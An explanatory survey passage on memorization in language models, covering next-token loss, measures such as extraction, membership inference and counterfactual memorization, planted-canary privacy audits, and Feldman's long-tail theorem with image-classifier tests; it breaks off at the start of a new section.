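# Counterfactual Memorization in Language Models: Rare Training Text and Privacy

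## Next-token training and three measures of memorization

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its builders train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts those documents well. Most of what the model learns is general, such as spelling, grammar and facts that thousands of pages repeat. Some of it comes from single documents, and researchers call this memorization. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found no definition of the term that the whole field accepts. The choice of definition matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same texts in opposite order.

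Suppose a home address, "Mara Ellwood, 47 Quarrier Lane, Eastmere", appears only on a village chess club's web page, while a bakery chain's slogan, "baked while you sleep, warm when you wake", appears on several thousand pages. Whether a model memorizes the address more than the slogan depends on how we measure memorization. Knowing how training works helps explain why.

### Tokens and the training loss

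Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies commonly contain between 24,000 and 200,000 tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several, so "Quarrier" might become "Qu", "arr" and "ier". Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that even a vocabulary of 24,000 has single tokens for nearly all of the 2,500 most frequent words.

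The model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every item in the vocabulary as the next token. Training then checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. The penalty is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For a text x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ it is

NLL(x) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model expected with certainty adds nothing to the sum. A token with probability one half adds 0.69, and one with probability one in a thousand adds 6.9. Researchers often divide the sum by n to get an average per token. Training consists of nudging the parameters, batch after batch, in whatever direction lowers this number. The formula contains no term for how useful or how private a token is. A higher probability for "47"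 after "Mara Ellwood," lowers the loss in the same way as a higher probability for "the" after "of", so the loss also rewards the storage of details that nothing else in the data would predict.

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so e^(−NLL) is also the probability that the model generates exactly this text when it samples one token at a time from its own predictions.

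Training usually comes in stages, starting with pretraining on general text. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters that was pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, with general web documents as the largest component. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained parameters on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as sample dialogues or an organisation's own files. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists patient records, hiring files, student essays and support tickets as examples of such files. Fine-tuning often keeps the same loss, though sometimes the loss is computed only on the answer, not the question.

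### One pass or many

An epoch is one full pass over the training data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) writes the number of training tokens as D = R × U, where U is the number of tokens in the data set and R is the number of epochs. Before 2024 most large models made a single pass, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Repetition has since become common because larger models need more training text, and the stock of public human writing grows more slowly than that demand (Chai and Xiong, 2026). *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning also often uses several epochs.

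The address appears only once in the data, but after ten epochs the model has trained on it ten times. A finding about text that occurs once may therefore hold for a model trained for many epochs but not for one trained for a single epoch.

A model trained for one epoch can still see the same text several times. For the open model Olmo 3, one epoch was 5.93 trillion tokens, but *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers included several copies of some material in that pass. Their pool contained 137 billion tokens of GitHub code and their final mixture contained 409 billion, so the code appeared about three times on average. The best web pages could appear up to seven times.

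Before adding copies, the same developers removed duplicates from 38.7 billion web documents. They first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the documents, and then near-duplicates, which made up 23% of the rest. Near-duplicates differ from another document only in small edits, such as a changed header. Finally, they removed repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more, which cut the remaining text by 14%. The chess club's page would pass all three filters. Most copies of the slogan would too, because they appear on different pages and the slogan is far shorter than 500 bytes. A copy would be removed only if it sat inside a longer repeated block. A deduplicated data set can therefore still contain the same short string thousands of times.

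### Four kinds of rarity

A small number of words account for most of the text in large collections. Kim found that the 2,500 most frequent words made up 74.4% of the running text in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and 75.5% in OpenWebText, another web collection. All other words, including names and misspellings, account for the remaining quarter, and most of them appear very rarely. These words form a long tail, meaning many items that are each infrequent but together make up a large share of the whole.

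Words are only one thing to count, though, and "rare" changes its meaning with the thing counted. Four meanings matter here.

A token can be rare. Some items in the vocabulary, a fragment of a foreign script for instance, hardly ever come up.

A sequence can be rare even if every token in it is common. "47", "Lane" and "Eastmere" may each occur often, while the full address occurs once. Nearly any twenty-word sentence written today is new as a sequence, even if it is dull.

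A document is rare, in the sense that matters for memorization, if it has few near-duplicates. Wikipedia's articles on small places in Virginia are common in this sense, although each is about a different place. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) quotes the sentence that these articles share, in which only the names of the place and the county change.

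Lastly, a fact can be rare, meaning that it appears only once in the training data, in any wording. In an example from Satvaty and colleagues, the training data contain the sentence "John Smith's phone number is 012345678." A model later produces a different sentence, in which someone has called John Smith and typed that number into a phone. A search for the original wording finds nothing, even though the model has revealed the number.

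Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose Mara Ellwood's address stood in an online directory whose ten thousand pages share one template and differ only in name and street. Documents like hers would be common, but her address would occur only once. If five websites instead gave the address in five different wordings, each sequence would be rare, but the fact would be less so. Personal data often resembles the directory case, in that phone numbers are common as a type but a particular person's number may well be rare. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports 70.2 million phone numbers in RedPajama, a large pretraining collection. In The Stack, a collection of source code, it reports 4.3 million email addresses and 4.4 million IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. These counts were made by machine, include some false matches, and leave out home addresses.

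### Three questions about one text

Once training is over, one can ask at least three things about a given text.

Extraction tests whether someone can get the model to output a training text. Researchers usually give the model the words that come before the text and check whether the text follows, often with 50 tokens of prompt and 50 tokens of continuation. An outsider who does not have the training data must first find a prompt that works, so success with the true preceding words is better evidence of what the model can reproduce than of what an outsider will get from it. The prompt also must not reveal the text being tested. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses the extreme case, in which the prompt contains a passage and tells the model to repeat it. A capable model will do so whether or not the passage was in its training data.

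Membership inference is the task of determining whether a given text was in the training data. The person asking already has the text and needs only a yes or a no. The simplest method is to answer yes when the model assigns the text a probability above a set threshold, but high probability alone is weak evidence. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do even if no training text contains exactly that count. Cooper and colleagues therefore insist on comparing the text with similar texts that were certainly not in the training data. For the address, these could be addresses of the same form on streets that do not exist.

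Counterfactual memorization measures how much better a model predicts a text because that text was in its training data. It is the model's expected performance on the text when the training data include it, minus its expected performance when they do not. The definition uses expected performance because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models.

Not all memorized sequences are extractable, as Cooper and colleagues put it, and some made-up numbers show how far the three measures can differ. Suppose that after the name "Mara Ellwood," the model gives the rest of the address a probability of one in 100,000, an NLL of 11.5. Extraction would fail in practice, because the address would appear about once in 100,000 attempts and a stranger could not tell it from the wrong ones. Now suppose that the same training without the chess club's page would have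 left the probability at one in a billion, an NLL of 20.7. Training on the page made the address ten thousand times more probable, so the counterfactual effect is large, a difference in NLL of 9.2. Membership inference could also succeed, because the model would give invented addresses of the same form probabilities near one in a billion, far below that of the real one.

The slogan shows the opposite pattern. After "baked while you sleep," the model continues with "warm when you wake" with a probability of, say, 95%, and extraction succeeds on the first try. But removing one of the bakery's pages from the training data leaves thousands of others that carry the slogan, so the probability stays near 95% and the counterfactual effect of that page on the slogan is about zero. For membership inference, the model's confidence is good evidence that the slogan was somewhere in the training data,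 but almost no evidence about whether any particular page was.

The model can store the slogan even when the slogan's counterfactual score is zero. The score measures the contribution of one document, which makes little difference when many others contain the same words. Removing all of the several thousand pages would make the slogan's probability fall sharply.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that all three measures, though their verdicts differ, compare the probability the model gives to the text with some reference. In extraction, if the model always outputs its most probable token, the reference is the set of competing tokens at each position. In membership inference, it is an estimate of how predictable such a text would be anyway. In counterfactual memorization, it is the same training procedure without the text. They consider this the cleanest reference available because everything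 the model could have learned from the rest of the data cancels out. A good estimate requires many trained models, so someone who has only the finished model has to approximate the comparison.

### The claim about rare text

Zhang and colleagues applied the counterfactual measure to language models, adapting a definition that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman had given for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. They reported that the score goes down as the number of near-duplicates goes up. In short, they claim that language models memorize rare text more than common text.

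Whether rarer text is more likely to be memorized depends on the measure. For extraction, the opposite is generally closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier measures of memorization increase with the number of times a text occurs, which is why they wanted a different one. For membership inference, the answer depends on whether one asks about a string or about a particular page.

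Under the counterfactual measure, much-repeated text scores low almost by arithmetic, as the slogan shows, and this would hold for nearly any method of learning. The claim that rare text scores high needs empirical support because it depends on how models train. If a model learned nothing from texts it saw only once, the address would score zero, just as the slogan does. The result therefore depends heavily on how many passes the model made over the data. It also depends on the kind of rarity. Zhang and colleagues write mainly about documents with few near-duplicates, and also about unusual tokens such as foreign words and words in capitals. Mara Ellwood's address may consist of ordinary tokens on a page that resembles many others. Findings about unusual documents or tokens do not settle whether a model memorizes a fact like hers, which appears once in the data.

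## Planted secrets and the likelihood loss

Mara Ellwood's address appears once in the training data, and nothing else there predicts it. Storing text that the model could not have guessed lowers the training loss most, but the model trains least on text that occurs only once.

### The loss saved by storing a string

Suppose a model that has never trained on a string gives it probability p. The string's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is then −log p. If training on the string raises its probability almost to one, its NLL falls almost to zero, so memorizing the string reduces its NLL by almost −log p. This reduction is larger for strings the model would otherwise have predicted poorly.

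Suppose a string of ten random digits and a ten-token string of ordinary prose each occur once in the training data, and each digit is a single token. A model that has not stored the digits can do no better on average than to give each possible digit a probability of 0.1. Its loss is then −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per digit, or 23.0 for all ten. If the model already predicts each prose token with probability 0.9, its loss is 0.105 per token, or 1.05 in total. Storing the digits therefore reduces the loss about 22 times as much as storing the prose.

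The same sum limits a text's counterfactual memorization score. NLL is never negative, so the score cannot exceed the text's NLL under OUT models, which trained without it. The digits can score up to 23.0, while the prose can score at most 1.05 even if the model reproduces it perfectly. A high limit doesn't require rare tokens, since digits are very common tokens and only their order is new.

### The gradient on the correct token

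The saving shows what storage is worth, but training proceeds in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the gradient. A model's last layer gives every vocabulary item k a score zₖ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

If c is the token that really came next, the loss at that position is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to z_c gives −1 from the first term and e^(z_c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which is just p_c, from the second:

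∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p_c. For every other token, the derivative is pₖ, so training lowers that token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it.

A random digit at probability 0.1 therefore gets a push of 0.9, and the prose token at 0.9 gets a push of 0.1. The push can never exceed one, so in a single update a token with probability one in a million gets almost the same push as a token with probability one in a thousand (0.999999 versus 0.999), even though storing it reduces the loss twice as much. These pushes act on the scores, and how far the parameters move also depends on the layers underneath, which is why researchers have measured gradients on natural text too.

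A model with unlimited capacity could set the probabilities after each prefix independently of all others. If a prefix occurs n times in the data and token k follows it nₖ times, those positions add −Σₖ nₖ log pₖ to the loss, where pₖ is the probability the model gives to k. That sum is lowest when pₖ = nₖ/n, so that the model matches the observed frequencies. A prefix that occurs once has only one observed continuation, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of one. Since almost any prefix of twenty words is unique, a model that fully minimised the loss would reproduce its entire training set.

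Real models stop far short of that. Motif 3, for example, was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Because models have limited capacity and often train on the data only once, it matters a great deal which strings get the most training.

### Frequent text and under-trained tokens

Storing a string lowers the total loss more when the string is repeated. Suppose the bakery's slogan adds 20 nats to the loss each time it occurs if the model has not stored it, and suppose it occurs 5,000 times. Storing it then lowers the total loss over the data set by 100,000 nats, compared with 20.7 for the address. The slogan also gets 5,000 updates in one pass, while the address gets one, followed by millions of updates on other text that may undo it. The loss therefore rewards storing any unpredictable string, but it makes repeated strings the first that a model can recite.

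Rare tokens have a further handicap. For every token in the vocabulary a model keeps an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up when the token comes in and that training adjusts. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, derived a bound on how much training a token's embedding can get:

E[Σₛ ‖gₛ‖²] ≤ τ · f · B · T · G²

Here gₛ is the gradient on the embedding at step s, τ is the number of steps, f is the token's share of the running text, and B · T is the number of tokens in a batch. G² is an upper limit on the squared gradient per token. The bound assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, the same G² for all tokens, and an embedding that receives a gradient only when its token is in the batch. Halving a token's frequency then halves the bound.

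In the paper's example, a model trains on 200 billion tokens in about 12.2 million steps. A token that occurs once in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 120 million tokens, would get about 1,660 updates, while a common token would get one at nearly every step. (The paper's figure of 1.66 billion updates for common tokens counts occurrences, but the number of updates can't exceed the 12.2 million steps.) In a model with one billion parameters, the researchers found that the embeddings of rare tokens had smaller magnitudes. Their growth slowed during training until they began to shrink, while the embeddings of common tokens kept growing.

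The third assumption holds for the table a model uses to read tokens. It fails for the output layer, where each token has a vector that helps determine its score. Many models use one table for both. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) derived the gradient on a rare token's output vector. It contains the p − 1 pull where the rare token is the correct next token and a push of size p in the opposite direction at every other position. So the vector moves even when its token is absent, mostly away from the contexts of other words.

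Yu and colleagues found that that push harms the prediction of rare tokens. In a small model trained on WikiText-103, perplexity (e raised to the average NLL per token) was 13 for frequent tokens and 439 for rare ones. When they damped the push on rare tokens, perplexity fell to 75 for those tokens and hardly changed for frequent ones. Scarcity alone therefore does not explain why models predict rare tokens so badly.

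A rare token thus has a high loss, but the model represents it poorly. An address made of ordinary tokens doesn't have this problem. Unexpected sequences of familiar tokens may therefore be the easiest to store, and the canary experiments below provide some evidence on this.

### A loss that puts more weight on distinctive words

*Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2026) seems to show that giving unpredictable tokens more weight reduces memorization, although we would expect an increase if high loss on those tokens drives memorization. Li, Larson and Leach multiplied each token's loss by a weight, which is the number of times the token occurs in its own sequence (TF, term frequency) times a factor that grows as fewer of the recent sequences contain it (IDF, inverse document frequency). They then rescaled the weights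 to average one.

They fine-tuned five models on 20,000 text sequences mixed with 100 Wikipedia passages, each repeated ten times. They then gave the models the start of each passage and measured the longest run of tokens that the output shared with the true continuation. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones), the weighted loss shortened that run by 14% on average. When they trained all 1.1 billion parameters of TinyLLaMA, the weighted loss reduced the average by 58%, from 8.3 tokens to 3.5, and the maximum from 128 tokens to 18.

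The result is compatible with the account above but barely tests it. After a unique prefix, the loss is still lowest when the model gives the next token a probability of one, whatever positive weight that token has. The weights only change which tokens the model learns faster. To recite a passage, the model has to produce every token correctly, and one poorly learned connecting word can send the output elsewhere. The weighted TinyLLaMA also predicted unseen Wikipedia text better, so it may have overfitted less.

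The formula also doesn't favour one-off secrets as clearly as its purpose suggests. With the 128 sequences that Li and colleagues used for their counts, a name that occurs once in one sequence has a raw weight of about 5.2. The word "the" has a raw weight of 12 if it occurs twelve times in a sequence and also appears in all the others. Every test passage occurred ten times, so the experiment measured recitation of repeated text. Testing the account would require planting a secret once and comparing its NLL under the two losses.

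### Secrets planted on purpose

Researchers had planted secrets years earlier. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the canary, an artificial text that one adds to the training data in order to look for it in the finished model. Their canaries contained random content, so storing one helps the model with no other text. (In that respect canaries differ from the rare examples in Feldman's theorem, which do help with new cases.)

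The researchers added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 megabytes of financial news. They then trained a recurrent network, an older design than today's transformers, to predict the text one character at a time. The network had about 600,000 parameters. After training, they typed the sentence as far as "078-", and the model filled in the remaining digits.

A completion like this shows that storage happened but gives no degree, so Carlini and colleagues defined a measure called exposure. One takes a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, lists all the ways R of filling it, and sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. The canary's position in the list is its rank, and

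exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

A canary in the middle of the list has exposure 1, and each further point halves the share of candidates that rank as high. With a billion candidates, the maximum is about 30. The candidates serve the same purpose as the OUT models in the counterfactual measure. A model that had never seen the canary should not assign its digits a lower loss than any others, so the losses of the unplanted candidates show roughly what the canary's loss would have been without training on it.

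In one run, the canary 281265017 ranked as the most likely of the billion possible numbers. Its NLL was 14.6 bits, compared with 18.6 for the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Nine digits that the model had not stored would have had an NLL of about 30 bits. Yet the canary's probability was only about one in 25,000, and the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary starts with 2. The model had clearly stored the number, but someone who let it generate text freely would probably not have seen it. The researchers recovered such canaries with a search algorithm, which worked only when exposure was at or near its maximum.

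The number of copies needed for memorization varied widely. The news model fully memorized a canary from one copy, while a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs needed four. In a word-based model trained on Wikipedia text, five copies of a canary made of eight random words made it extractable under some training settings but not others. In Smart Compose, which completes sentences in Gmail, even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to 10, and canaries with very few copies showed no measurable memorization. The main reason for the difference is that the small models made many passes over their data, whereas Smart Compose trained on billions of sequences and processed each copy far fewer times. The often-repeated result that a network memorized a number it had seen "once" therefore refers to a number that appeared once in the data but was processed many times during training.

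To find out when memorization begins, Carlini and colleagues measured exposure after every batch while training on a tenth of the news text. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary and tended to fall in between. After one epoch it was 3, which puts the canary in the top eighth of the candidates, so seeing the canary once had a slight effect on that small model. After three epochs it was 8, which puts the canary in the top 1/256.

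This timing explains why the usual remedies for overfitting failed. Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out text stops falling. When the model was trained on a twentieth of the news text, this happened at epoch 10, the same epoch at which the canary's exposure peaked. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, reduced overfitting but did not change exposure. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no significant difference at rates that left accuracy intact. Only training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record, removed the effect.

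This is less surprising given the gradient, which gives each digit of the canary a push of about 0.9 from the first epoch onwards. The model can therefore store the canary before it has learned everything general. Carlini and colleagues also suggested that such memorization may be a necessary part of learning, but one small network and a quarter of a megabyte of text are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

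To check that the effect was not limited to planted strings, they trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose mail a US regulator had made public. They could extract three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they looked for.

### Secrets that the model can copy

The most direct test of the mechanism came from OpenAI. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) kept the secret and the number of repetitions the same and changed only how predictable the secret was. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. Each of 64 canaries added an invented customer name and a random four-digit code, which the model had to repeat in its answer. The code was visible in the question in one version and replaced with "[redacted]" in the other. After training, they hid the code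 in both cases and measured exposure, which could reach at most 13.3.

Median exposure stayed below 1.2 after 64 appearances when the code had been visible, hardly above chance, but exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the code had been hidden. The formula predicts this difference. When the code is visible, the model learns to copy it, so the probability of each digit goes to nearly one, the push of 1 − p vanishes, and the model doesn't learn to associate the code with the customer's name. When the researchers put a different code in the question, the model gave the new one every time, which confirmed that it was copying. Exposure generally fell between the visible and hidden cases when the code was disguised by a simple rule that turned each digit into the name of a fruit.

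In Mara Ellwood's case, a second copy of the address on the chess club's page would therefore add less to memorization than a second copy elsewhere. The model could copy the second address from the first, so only the first would produce much loss.

The same experiments show that a text's rarity does not alone determine how strongly a model stores it, even when the text is pure noise. When hidden codes appeared eight times each and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was constant, their median exposure was 3.7 if they appeared in the first fifth of training and 13.3 if they appeared in the last fifth. When the learning rate shrank towards the end, the figures were 8.8 and 1.3. Exposure also depended on how often other canaries appeared. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all canaries appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the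 others appeared more often.

### Canaries made of rare tokens

The digits in all these canaries are common tokens in a rare order. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, varied the tokens themselves. They added a short secret to the end of ordinary text and fine-tuned ten models on conversations, with each canary appearing about once. Then they tried to tell the planted canaries from others that they had held back, using only the model's loss. The secret was a random token, one of the least frequent tokens in the data, a pair of tokens that seldom follow each other, or a new token that the model had never trained on. (*The Last Iterate Advantage*, a paper from 2024, had already used tokens that were missing from the fine-tuning data.)

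The table gives the percentage of planted canaries identified in three of the ten models, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unplanted canaries.

| Secret | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 4.2 | 42.8 | 44.2 |
| Infrequent token | 15.0 | 56.0 | 49.6 |
| Unlikely pair | 19.2 | 59.0 | 52.4 |
| New token | 49.6 | 56.4 | 28.2 |

Infrequent tokens and unlikely pairs outperformed random tokens in all ten models, and new tokens did so in all but Llama-3.2-1B. This is compatible with the finding that rare tokens get very little training. The rare token here is the answer to be predicted, so the quality of its input embedding hardly matters, and even one update can greatly change the probability of a token that has had almost no training.

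When a canary contains a new token, the model may learn little more than that the token exists. A drop in the token's loss shows that some canary containing it was in the data, which is enough for membership inference. But it doesn't show that the model has linked the token to the text before it, as it would have to link an address to a name. Real personal data also contains no tokens that are new to the model. The unlikely pairs are closer to real cases, and they fit the guess that models store unexpected combinations.

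These figures come from training with the loss computed only on the secret. When Panda and colleagues computed the loss over the whole text, as pretraining does, detection of new tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 49.6% to 13.2%, and random tokens became undetectable. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because the loss on the ordinary text then adds noise to the comparison.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found that a string of completely random tokens is often not the best canary, even though it is the least predictable. They had a model write fake office emails at different temperatures. Temperature divides all the scores before the softmax, so a high value evens out the probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. At temperature 1 the emails read normally. At 2 they start in plain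 English and then break down into fragments from several scripts, and at infinity every token is equally likely. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on the Enron emails with these canaries mixed in.

Sixty tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary of 260,000 have a total loss of at least 748 nats on average, so memorizing them can reduce the loss the most. Yet under LoRA they were weak canaries unless the data repeated them 30 times. With ten repetitions in the one-billion-parameter model, the temperature that made canaries easiest to detect rose with the number of trained parameters. It was 1 or below in the smallest LoRA setting, 1.5 in the middle one and 2 in the largest. When all parameters were trained, the test perfectly identified every kind of canary above temperature 1, including random tokens. A larger possible reduction in loss thus favors memorization, but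 how much of that reduction the model can achieve depends on its capacity.

The canaries that were easiest to recover were more natural than those that were easiest to detect. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the larger model 50 tokens of a canary and checked the next ten, canaries generated at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 worked best. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) likewise found that canaries far from normal text have little influence on what a model writes. An audit that relies on strange tokens can therefore be very good at detecting that a model has stored something but provide little information about which details the model will reproduce.

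The canary most like Mara Ellwood's address was one of Mitchell and colleagues' comparison cases, a fixed sentence with an invented name, age, address, occupation and phone number filled in. It gave a weaker signal than the best of the sampled emails, probably because thousands of these canaries shared the same wording. The model would soon have learned to predict that wording, which left only the personal details to store.

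## Feldman's long-tail theorem

Storing Mara Ellwood's address lowers the loss on the training data, but developers want a model that predicts new text well. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, under certain assumptions, a learner that keeps the general patterns but drops everything it saw only once makes more errors on new cases than it has to.

Feldman set out to explain why the most accurate classifiers memorize training labels, which standard theory treats as a fault that good training should prevent. Many classifiers label 95 to 100% of their training images correctly but only 50 to 80% of new ones. They even reproduce wrong labels in the training data, which they can do only by memorizing those labels individually.

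### Label memorization

Let A be a training algorithm, S a data set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and h the trained model. Feldman defined the memorization of label i, the model for the later counterfactual measure, as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i]

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. Suppose the data contain one photo of a white peacock. If models trained on the photo label it "peacock" 98% of the time and models trained without it do so 13% of the time, the score is 0.85.

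If a model can't work out a label from the other examples, it can get that label right only by memorizing it. Averaged over the data set, the memorization score is almost exactly the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A classifier that gets 100% on training data and 70% on new data therefore has an average score of about 0.3.

### The cost of ignoring singletons

Feldman modelled the data as a mixture of N subpopulations. Photos of birds, for example, divide into species, and each species into close-ups, birds in flight and so on. Every subpopulation has one correct label and a frequency (its share of all the data). The learner may know roughly how the frequencies are distributed, but not which subpopulation has which frequency, and the labels can't be used to work this out. The learner receives n random examples, in which some subpopulations appear many times,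 some once (the singletons) and some never.

In its simplest form, the theorem is

error(A) ≥ optimal error + τ₁ · E[number of singletons that A gets wrong]

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here error(A) is the expected share of new examples that A's model mislabels, and the optimal error is the lowest that any algorithm could reach with n examples. The optimal error is usually above zero because some new examples come from subpopulations absent from the sample. The symbol α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the probability that one draw hits this subpopulation and the other n − 1 miss it. The numerator has one more factor of α, for the chance that the next example also comes from it. So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once.

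Since labels and frequencies are independent, the proof can write the expected error as a sum over subpopulations, where each term is the probability of a wrong label times the expected frequency. The learner can only guess the labels of subpopulations missing from the sample, but the data contains the right labels for the rest. The sum is therefore lowest when the learner reproduces every label it has seen, and each singleton it gets wrong adds τ₁ to the expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

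One of Feldman's examples, with n set to 1,000, shows how much this can matter. It has two equally likely labels and two kinds of subpopulation.

| | Useful rare cases | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of all data | 50% | 50% |
| Expected singletons in the sample | 184 | 500 |

The average frequency behind the 684 singletons is

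τ₁ = (184 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.000001) / 684 ≈ 0.00027

A learner that ignores the singletons and guesses gets about 342 of them wrong. That adds 342 × 0.00027 = 0.092, or 9.2 percentage points, to its error. The best possible learner already has an error of 34.2%, because two thirds of new examples come from subpopulations outside the sample. Ignoring the singletons raises this to 43.4%.

Nearly all of the loss comes from the 184 useful cases. Guessing on the 500 outliers would lose only 0.025 points, so an ideal learner would skip them. But the learner can't tell the two kinds apart, because each of the 684 examples occurs once and nothing in the data, including the label, shows how often its subpopulation will come up again. To avoid losing the 9 points, the learner has to memorize all 684 labels, although 73% of them barely help.

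The argument needs subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Suppose the useful half of the data came from 50 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100. Almost all of them would appear several times in the sample, nearly every singleton would be an outlier, and ignoring the singletons would lower accuracy by less than 0.04 points. A tail of only outliers therefore gives a learner no reason to memorize. Under Zipf's law, where the i-th most frequent item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, plenty of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. For 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, Feldman calculated that τ₁ is about 0.47/n and that 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, guessing on the singletons lowers accuracy by about 7 points.

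The result still holds when some labels are wrong. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, by a margin κ, the learner should still memorize it, and the added error from not doing so is κ times what it would be without wrong labels. The learner doesn't need to memorize a wrong label in a well-represented subpopulation, because it can infer the correct one from the other examples.

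Limiting memorization also lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman considered a ten-class problem with 5,000 subpopulations and a learner whose memorization score could not exceed 0.5. The limit lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points with 10,000. If one data set combines a group of each size, accuracy falls more than twice as much for the smaller group. Differential privacy, which limits the score by design, has the same effect.

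### Tests on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real image classifiers behave like this. Measuring the score by leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs, so they trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Each image was in the training set of about 70% of the models, so they could use the same models to score every image, comparing those trained on it with the rest. They trained 4,000 models on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection.

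About 32% of the ImageNet images had a score of 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is small but fits the theorem, especially since removing the mislabelled images should not have hurt accuracy.

The theory also predicts that memorizing a single image should help a model classify particular new images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 points. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, where the digits vary little, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs covered 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with just one training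 image. When the researchers removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, about 2% of the data, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the loss was on the paired test images, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for truly new pictures. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series, split between the training and test data. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those were unrelated photos of similar-looking objects.

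Removing an image also removes everything else the network could learn from it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test that keeps the data and uses a penalty during training to suppress memorization. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very few training images for some classes, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while accuracy on larger classes improved in only some cases. This fits Feldman's account, though 80 images is far more than one, and such a strong penalty may also have blocked other learning.

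Zheng and Jiang (2022) found the same pattern for text in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*. On three tasks, removing the most memorized training texts lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. However, their models classified texts and did not predict the next token.

### Storing the whole example

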